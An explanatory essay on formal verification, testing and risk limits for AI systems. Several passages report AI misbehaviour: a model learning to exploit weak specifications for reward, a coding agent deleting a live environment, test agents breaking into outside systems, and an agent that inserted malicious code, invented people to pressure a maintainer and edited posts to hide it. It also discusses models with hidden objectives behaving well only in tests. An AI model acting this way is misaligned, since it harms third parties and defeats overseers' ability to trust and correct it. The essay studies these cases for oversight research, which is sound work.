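If somebody alters the original photo slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves only slightly too. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies labelled "dog" cannot fall far. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved exactly how much alteration is safe. If a noisy copy is labelled "dog" with a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is more than one half, the most likely label stays "dog" for every photo within the distance

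*R* = σ × *z*(*p*),

where σ (the Greek letter sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, and *z*(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies.

The program can only estimate *p*. If all 1,000 copies come out as "dog", one can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, for which *z* is 2.46. With σ at 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the safe distance is 1.23, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker could therefore change one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 without affecting the label. But VGGNet16's photos have 150,528 colour values, and if the attacker changed them all equally, the guarantee would cover a change of only about 0.003 in each, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness.

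The guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the sample may be unrepresentative. Reducing this risk to one in a million shrinks the safe distance only to 1.10. A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the network, so the developer must run the network 1,000 times per answer. The network must also handle noise well. The theorem shows only that a label is stable, so the guarantee can also cover a wrong label.

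### What researchers have proved about transformers

Frontier language models are transformers. For each word or piece of a word, a transformer calculates how much weight to give each of the others, a step called attention. Attention multiplies calculated quantities together, so fixing which units are on or off does not make the network a linear formula.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves how accurate a tiny transformer is across every possible input. The transformer has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and it takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. That is few enough to test them all, but each additional number in the input would multiply the total by 64.

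To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out what the transformer had learned, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. It pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so a 63 gets about 40 times as much as a 60. A proof that uses this explanation can deal with many inputs together. Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways of constructing proofs and tried them on 151 transformers trained for the same task. Three of them show what a shorter proof costs:

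| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| separate the network into its three paths and check each fully | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times less computing than the first. But its guarantee allows for nearly 800,000 wrong answers, while the transformers actually give about 13,000 on average. The guarantee is this loose because the explanation behind the proof leaves out small, noise-like effects in each part of the network. Nobody knows how these effects combine, so the proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. In a network with many layers, these assumed errors could grow until the guarantee was worthless.

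Researchers have since constructed similar proofs for transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and some related mathematical tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have so far done by hand, as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. It explores building the proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a list of features shared across its layers. AI systems are also getting better at finding proofs and might help write these. But whoever or whatever writes the proof would still need a nearly complete explanation of how the model works, and nobody has one for a frontier model.

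For now, compact proofs may be most useful for judging explanations of how a model works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. More faithful explanations give better bounds, so researchers can measure whether they have understood a model or only found a plausible explanation.

Work on real language models has produced weaker results. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 124-million-weight model from 2019, still predicts the same next word when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified that the prediction stays the same in 40% of 50 samples. Such changes are almost certainly too small to turn one word into another, so even certifying every sample would not show that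 the model reacts sensibly to a rephrased question.

These certificates are also not proofs, because the method only estimates its margin of error and then multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 2 produced no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but a certificate could still be wrong in an untested case.

### Two obstacles for language models

An imaginary computer with unlimited speed would overcome one of the obstacles to verifying a language model and leave the other untouched.

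The imaginary computer would overcome the obstacle of the computation's size. Suppose we want to verify a precise property, such as that a model never outputs a certain password. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word pieces, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible prompts of just eight pieces. Since this number is finite, undecidability is no barrier, and the imaginary computer could try them all. A real verifier would have to check huge groups of prompts at once.

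*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of the filters that screen a language model's conversations, explains why such grouping works badly for text. All the photos within a small distance of a given photo form a simple region, but sentences have no such neighbourhoods. Changing "always" to "never" reverses the meaning of an instruction, while entirely different wording may preserve it. Exact solvers are too slow for deep transformers. Faster, approximate methods lose precision at every attention layer, until their bounds are too loose to be informative.

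*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) takes a different approach, looking for systematic correspondences between types of transformer and simpler mathematical machines that theorists already understand well. An automaton moves between defined states, as the traffic-light controller does, and a weighted automaton also attaches numbers to its moves. If someone could translate a language model faithfully into such a machine, verifiers could use established methods on it. Research has not reached that point yet, as the word "Towards" at the start of the paper's subtitle indicates.

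Even with unlimited computing power, verifiers would still lack a formal property that means "harmless". They could compute the model's reply to every prompt, but they could not determine which replies to count as violations.

The safeNLP problems in the 2026 competition are an example of what researchers verify instead. Some of the sentences in safeNLP ask a chatbot whether it is human, and others ask for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence, along with several rewordings, into lists of 30 numbers. The task is then to prove or disprove that a small network, with about 4,000 weights, assigns the right category to every point in the smallest box that contains those lists. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 problems and disproved it for the other 662.

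That is a precise property of a small network, and such a filter could be useful. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording might fall outside the box, and a point inside it might not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 violations may never occur in practice. Even a perfect filter would only recognise what a person was asking about, so the chatbot could still give a harmful answer.

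Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one could also ask how likely an unsafe reply is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for mathematically valid limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs, and criticises earlier methods for giving only estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. Such limits would be closer to what a regulator needs than local robustness is, though they would still depend on how someone defines "unsafe".

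### The Singapore Consensus and what has changed since

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), concludes that formal verification and other methods of putting numerical limits on risk could not yet support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, although further work might change that.

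Some of the leading advocates of provable safety put their names to the document containing this assessment. Max Tegmark helped to coordinate the writing, and David Dalrymple contributed. Other contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who might be expected to doubt that proof is practical.

Research from 2026 doesn't overturn this conclusion. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Verification tools have become very good at checking precise properties of small networks and narrow properties of some large ones. The strongest result covered here for a complete language model is for GPT-2, which is seven years old and far smaller than a frontier model. It was certified only for tiny changes, and without a strict proof. Vibecheck's success suggests that better tools could arrive quickly, but a faster verifier would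 help only with the size of the computation. People would still have to specify what it should verify.

*The Singapore Consensus* also lists research that would leave much of the network unverified. One option, proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro, is to turn part of what a network has learned into verified code, though some knowledge is hard to convert. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket and can usually write the method as a program, but could not write one for recognising their own mother. Another option is to prove that the software around a model, including the code the model writes and the barriers meant to contain it, meets a precise specification. These proofs are also listed among the methods that cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier systems.

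## What proofs about AI-written software do and do not secure

A company that cannot verify its AI model may still be able to verify a program that the model writes. It would have the model write a proof along with the program, then deploy only the program. Tegmark calls this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, in which people describe what they want in plain English and accept code that may have bugs.

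Sorting a list of numbers shows the steps:

1. People write a specification. For any input list, the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same numbers, each as often as it appears in the input.
2. The model writes a program. It might take the numbers one at a time and insert each into the output just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none.
3. The model writes a proof. At every stage, the output holds exactly the numbers taken so far, in ascending order. That is true at the start, when the output is empty. Each insertion keeps it true, because nothing before the new number is larger than it and everything after it is. So it is still true when the input runs out.
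4. A small program, the checker, tests the proof. If any step is invalid, the model has to try again.
5. A compiler translates the program into machine instructions, and a computer runs them.

The proof covers lists of any length, and the company can switch the neural network off before anyone uses the program.

### What people still have to trust

Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that nobody has to trust the model, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. People still have to trust the specification, the checker, the compiler and the hardware.

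The proof checker can have bugs, like those that AI found in the core of Lean in 2026. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider that an AI may have exploited such a bug.

A compiler can introduce an error into a correct program, but engineers can avoid relying on the compiler by proving facts about the machine instructions it produces. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what two companies believe to be the first published proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, a widely used processor design. Such a proof still relies on mathematical descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs programs, and either could contain mistakes.

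Proving facts about the machine instructions also avoids relying on an AI's description of the program. If an AI reads a program and describes it in a proof language, the proof concerns the description, which may be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. The real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one, but the AI's description kept both. In tests the paper cites, frontier models wrote descriptions with nearly perfect grammar that matched the real code's behaviour only about 46% of the time.

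Verified code can also fail because of something it depends on. Libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, produced wrong outputs because of a bug in the layer of code that gives it access to special processor instructions. Symbolic Software (2026) objected that the distinction between the layer and the library doesn't matter to people whose systems were affected. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) announced in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the verification company Cryspen was revising its documentation to state more precisely what its proofs guarantee.

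### How often AI succeeds

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on thousands of small tasks. Each task supplied a formal specification, and the model had to write both the program and the proof. When it failed, it received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total. A script rejected known tricks, such as telling the checker to assume something false, which makes any claim provable.

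The success rates that Tegmark reported in 2025 count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. Single models did less well:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models scored low in Lean mainly because most of the Lean proofs they had learned from were about mathematics, not code. The models did better at adding proofs to existing Dafny programs. Tegmark gives a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year for that task, but the first figure is for one model and the second is for several combined. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, still a large improvement.

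Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. In a thesis that Tegmark supervised, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) got better results in Lean without changing the model. Software that splits a proof into smaller goals and repairs failed attempts raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46% to 69%. Results remained weak on a much bigger job from a project to verify a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses.

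### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, an operating system core that controls what every other program may do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Few companies could put that much work into verifying their software.

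In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which started from existing fuzz tests. These tests run a program on many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every possible input for Claude to prove.

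Claude proved that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. Fuzzing could not have established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs come to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is too long for anyone to read in full, but a proof-checking program can verify them.

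Claude's proofs establish much less about each program than seL4's proof does. Tolmach and Klaus explain that seL4 does exactly what its specification requires for every input, whereas Claude's proofs mostly show that a program won't crash. They assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a simplified model of Linux and RISC-V, a processor design that few PCs or phones use. They also cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use.

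OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian account of the project, adds that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. The proof for a repaired library applies only to the repaired version and does not protect users who keep the old one.

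A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Software has a logic bug when it breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payroll system might run smoothly for years while showing every employee the chief executive's salary.

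AI can prove more when someone has already written precise rules for what the software must do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. In November, Google DeepMind's agents proved, down to the machine instructions, that code from Signal provides the app's core cryptographic protections. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the proof at more than three million lines.

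A year earlier, Tegmark had said that a separate project would make Signal "the first ever formally verified messaging app". DeepMind's proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). For this reason, Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and name the properties they have proved.

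### What the Riemann hypothesis adds

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

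An AI that can help prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics will probably not struggle for long to prove that a file reader never crashes. Proofs about software tend to require less mathematical insight but cover far more tedious cases, and the library project suggests that AI can handle those too. So AI's ability to write proofs no longer seems to be the main constraint.

However, mathematicians had agreed for more than 160 years on what the Riemann hypothesis states, and the statement fits into a sentence. People only had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the one Riemann had meant, and didn't have to read 17 million lines. Most software, such as a hospital's records system, has no short, agreed statement of what it should do.

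Companies that use AI for this work have had the same difficulty. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs. Succinct's staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until an auditor could read them.

### A correct proof of the wrong specification

Suppose the sorting specification had required only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and the proof would be very short. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the user would lose their data.

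Models learn to exploit such gaps. Tan trained a model to write verified Dafny programs by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted them. Its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but it had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan then removed the faulty tasks and let the model revise its answers, and the score rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

The problem also affects the 2025 scores. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were bad translations, so roughly a quarter of these successes proved something other than what people intended.

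A specification can also be impossible to violate because its conditions can never be met. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI's version stated that *x* is a whole number. Since 3ˣ never equals 5 for a whole number, Lean will accept a proof of the claim. A security guarantee that applies only if an attacker satisfies certain conditions could likewise be empty if no attacker can satisfy them.

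Having a second AI review the specification helps only partly. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that AI had written. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests keeping part of the specification secret from the developers and using it as an independent test, though somebody still has to think of the requirements to put in it. If the developers of the sorting program knew only about ascending order, a program that returned an empty list would fail the hidden requirement to keep all the numbers.

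### From verified code to safe AI

People can specify sorting completely because everything that matters is in the input and output lists, but advice has effects outside the program. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Tegmark co-wrote, draws this distinction between ordinary software, which engineers check against a known description of a machine, and AI systems, which act in surroundings their designers only partly know.

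A chatbot company could still prove useful things about the software around its model, for example that one customer can never read another's conversations. Such proofs would not stop the chatbot from telling a patient to double a dangerous dose.

An agent can also do damage with software that has no errors. Tan recounts that in late 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had access to a live system, decided that the best fix for a routine problem was to delete and rebuild the system's environment. This caused a 13-hour outage of a tool that customers use to track their costs. The deletion command presumably worked as its programmers intended, so proving it correct would not have prevented the deletion.

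Verified software could also have helped by blocking the deletion of a live system until a second person approved. Even a clever agent cannot get past a flawless permission check unless it deceives someone into approving the action. Removing flaws from the software that restricts agents improves human control. The July break-in, for example, began with a flaw in software meant to keep agents off the internet. But someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and an agent limited to what a short list of rules allows is less useful than the ones companies now sell.

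### Whether a network's skills can become programs

Tegmark replies that people should deploy verified programs extracted from the most powerful networks, rather than the networks themselves. He observes that cats cannot write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, and that a system close to superintelligence would therefore be very good at putting its knowledge into a form people can trust.

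Tegmark's direct evidence, such as the toy network that had learned to add, is slight. The vericoding scores show that models can write programs to a given specification, but they don't measure how much of what a model can do has a specification, or how much of a skill is preserved when the model writes it as a program.

Researchers could test the conjecture by taking a network that detects tumours in scans, asking successive AI models to write ordinary programs for the same job, and measuring how far each program falls short of the network on new scans. If Tegmark is right, the gap should shrink as the models improve. A program that matched the network only by including millions of unexplained numbers would not count, because it would be another network.

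Even if the conjecture is true, it may not be enough. Suppose today's model has 100 skills and can turn 20 of them into programs, while a later model has 1,000 skills and can convert half. The share converted has more than doubled, but the number of skills that work only inside the network has grown from 80 to 500. Some of these, such as negotiating a contract or comforting a patient, might be worth a lot of money, and a company that refused to deploy the network would lose that business to one that did. Besides better tools, Tegmark's plan therefore needs a law or an agreement to keep such networks out of use.

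### Which legal requirements such proofs could meet

Regulators would have existing practice to build on. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) notes that formal methods have been part of developing and certifying critical systems for many years. The amount of work required changed in 2026. A rule that would once have required decades of expert work for each program might now require weeks of computing and a careful review of the specification.

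A government could begin with software that is small, widely used and exposed to attackers. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends codebases of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. For a power company or a hospital, suppliers could already aim to prove requirements such as these:

- a program that reads files or messages from outside never makes a memory error on any input up to a stated size;
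- a compression or encryption routine follows its published standard;
- a remote-control system carries out no command without a valid credential.

An inspector could rerun the proof checker on the program in use, without relying on the supplier's word. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in a safety case, and judges it partly by how well the verified model matches the real system and how clearly its assumptions can be traced. A supplier would have to repeat the proof after every update, but AI reduces the work enough to make this manageable. Old control systems that run many tasks at once would be harder to verify, because the library proofs assumed a single task.

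AI developers could also meet a few requirements of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to stop its model. The company could prove that its control software, after receiving a stop order, sends no further work to any machine on its list. The proof would not cover copies of the model running on other machines.

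## What testing and numerical risk limits can show

Even if a company can prove that its stop order works, the proof does not show how likely the model is to do serious harm before someone gives the order. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors cannot prove that disasters are impossible either, so they set a maximum probability for them. A law could do the same for frontier models and require each developer to show that its model stays below the limit.

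### Limits for aircraft, reactors and AI

Under American and European rules, each type of system failure that would destroy an airliner may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by system failures. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so system failures could cause at most one accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to once in a billion hours.

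The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from risks that people already run. In 1986 it decided that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in other accidents. Its staff use a simpler benchmark, under which a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of reactor operation. Most of those reactors were outside the United States, and the three at Fukushima had a common cause, so the record does not refute the American calculations. Still, it is a reason to be wary of risk figures that engineers have calculated but not measured.

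The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested in interviews that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be below about one in 100 million a year. In a world of eight billion people, that limit equals an average of 80 deaths a year, although extinction would kill everyone at once.

Some experts believe the risk is far higher than Russell's limit. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Other researchers give far lower figures, and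 there is no accident record to show who is right. Still, a developer could hardly claim to meet Russell's limit while its own safety researchers make estimates like these.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of probabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company promises extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in nine companies' policies. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is much easier than estimating how often it will cause harm. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds.

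An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies choose the thresholds instead of companies. The agencies would set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities, and the safeguards required at each level. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country had not defined which harms and risks from AI are acceptable. It concluded that the government should decide this and answer to Parliament for it.

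### The rule of three

Suppose a government did choose a number. A developer tests its model *n* times and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became less than 5% likely, so they solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

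*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that.

| Trials without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 a day |
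| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

If a model passes a thousand tests without a failure and a million people then use it once a day, up to 3,000 of them could still experience a failure each day.

Showing that software meets the aviation limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running in parallel would still need 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, used similar calculations in 1993 to argue that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software that lives depend on. If the software fails and engineers correct it, they have to start counting again because the corrected software is a new version.

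AI developers can accumulate test hours faster by running many copies of a model at once. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in 125 days. That would be expensive, and people or other AI models would have to judge what every copy did, but it is conceivable. Russell's limit concerns the whole world, which can't be copied. Showing by the rule of three that the limit is met would take 300 million years without an extinction.

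### Why AI tests break the rule's assumptions

The rule is valid if the tests are a random sample of real uses, the failures are independent, and the testers notice every failure. AI tests don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Real use includes situations that nobody thought to test. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests that perfectly represent 99% of its uses, and the other 1% is something new. The tests support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in familiar uses, but the model might fail in every unfamiliar one, so the overall limit is about 1.3%. More tests of familiar uses can't bring that limit below 1%.

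A company may also know that its model will be used under different conditions from those tested. Many tests cover the product that customers will get, with its filters and monitoring, but employees may use the model without them. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

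Some users also look for failures on purpose. If one prompt in ten million gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, a thousand random tests have a 99.99% chance of missing it. But an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and post it online. How hard the prompt is to find therefore matters far more than the failure rate in random tests, so companies pay experts to attack their models. A month of failed attacks is useful evidence, but the rule of three can't be used to estimate a failure rate from it, because the next attacker may be cleverer or try something new.

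Failures in different copies of a model aren't independent, because every copy has the same weights. A flaw that affects one copy can affect all of them on the same day.

Finally, testers may overlook failures. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three break-ins to other organisations' systems. The company had used an AI agent to select the transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, and they showed a fourth break-in, from January.

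### The AI Security Institute's incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, while comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off, to find out the most the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

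AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

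Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of 35. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. A model that took such actions as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs, so their record is only weak evidence that they are safer.

Even these percentages rely on the false assumption that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One run could therefore make misbehaviour more likely in the next. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

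AISI accepts that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it exceeded its scope, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without the mistake. The software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" with the internet on and the filters off. That is a fair point, and the 21% does not carry over to ordinary use. But the incident shows that the model could deceive real people over a sustained period without being told to.

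AISI could not yet say when the agent realised it was affecting real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. If it thought those people were part of the test, it might behave better in real use. But a model that can tell tests from real use could also behave well only during tests.

### What a clean record cannot rule out

Laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests, which judge a model only by what it does, cannot provide this evidence. A model that hides an objective during tests produces the same record as a model that has none.

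Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the argument precise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective and can recognise every test. Such a model is as certain to pass every test as an honest one, so the probability is still 10% after a million passed tests. If the model could recognise only some of the tests, a clean record would lower the probability, so researchers have good reason to make tests harder to distinguish from real use.

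Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a certain ability or treats groups of people differently. They examined 21 laws, treaties and other documents on AI and concluded that the evidence available to outside inspectors often falls short of what the rules assume. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so the survey is provisional, but the argument about hidden objectives does not depend on it.

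Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to look inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to predict something, such as whether the model is being deceptive. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They propose that outside inspectors use secure computers to repeat such measurements, test the effects of disabling parts of the network, and compare the model before and after safety training.

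A probe with this accuracy would be useful in an investigation but hard to rely on in daily operation. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches at least 95. It also flags about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. The probe might also miss a kind of deception that the researchers had no examples of. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a developer could train a model to score well on the probe, and that current secure computers could handle mid-sized models but not the complete set of measurements on the largest ones.

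### Combining evidence in a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so a developer can combine several in a structured argument called a safety case. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Brauner (2024) argues that frontier developers should have to make a safety case, because tests easily miss problems and governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly.

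Take the agent that pays a company's invoices. Suppose it makes 100,000 payments a year, and the main claim is that it will very probably lose the company less than £1 million a year through unauthorised payments. The safety case could rest on three smaller claims:

- The agent attempts an unauthorised payment at most once in 1,000 payments. The evidence is 3,000 clean tests.
- A second AI model, which checks every payment, misses at most one bad payment in 100. The evidence is that it caught all of 300 that testers had planted.
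- No payment can exceed £10,000. The evidence is a formal proof about the payment software.

If the two models fail independently, at most one payment in 100,000 is both unauthorised and overlooked. That is about one a year, and each would lose the company no more than £10,000. It would take at least 100 such payments to lose £1 million.

Now suppose that both models were trained on similar data, and that any forged invoice good enough to fool the agent also fools the checker. The checker then stops none of the agent's bad payments, so one payment in 1,000 is bad, which means 100 a year and a loss of up to £1 million. The test results could be exactly the same as before, because the planted payments might not have included forgeries that good. The safety case depends on the two models making errors independently, so an inspector should ask for evidence that they do.

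An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 gives reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and different people make similar mistakes on them. Two AI models from the same company have much more in common than those programmers did.

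Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which succeeds the 2025 document on research priorities, also treats testing before release as one precaution among several. Its principles include monitoring during use, the ability to interrupt a system, and human oversight.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nearest thing to a public safety case for a frontier model is a series of risk reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the report had grown to 186 pages and covered automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons as well as misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Anthropic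 now rated the risk from misalignment as low.

METR has reviewed several of these reports and has had access to passages that the public does not see. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR judged whether Anthropic had supplied enough information and analysed it rigorously. It thought the report generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Even with this access, METR was working from material that Anthropic had supplied.

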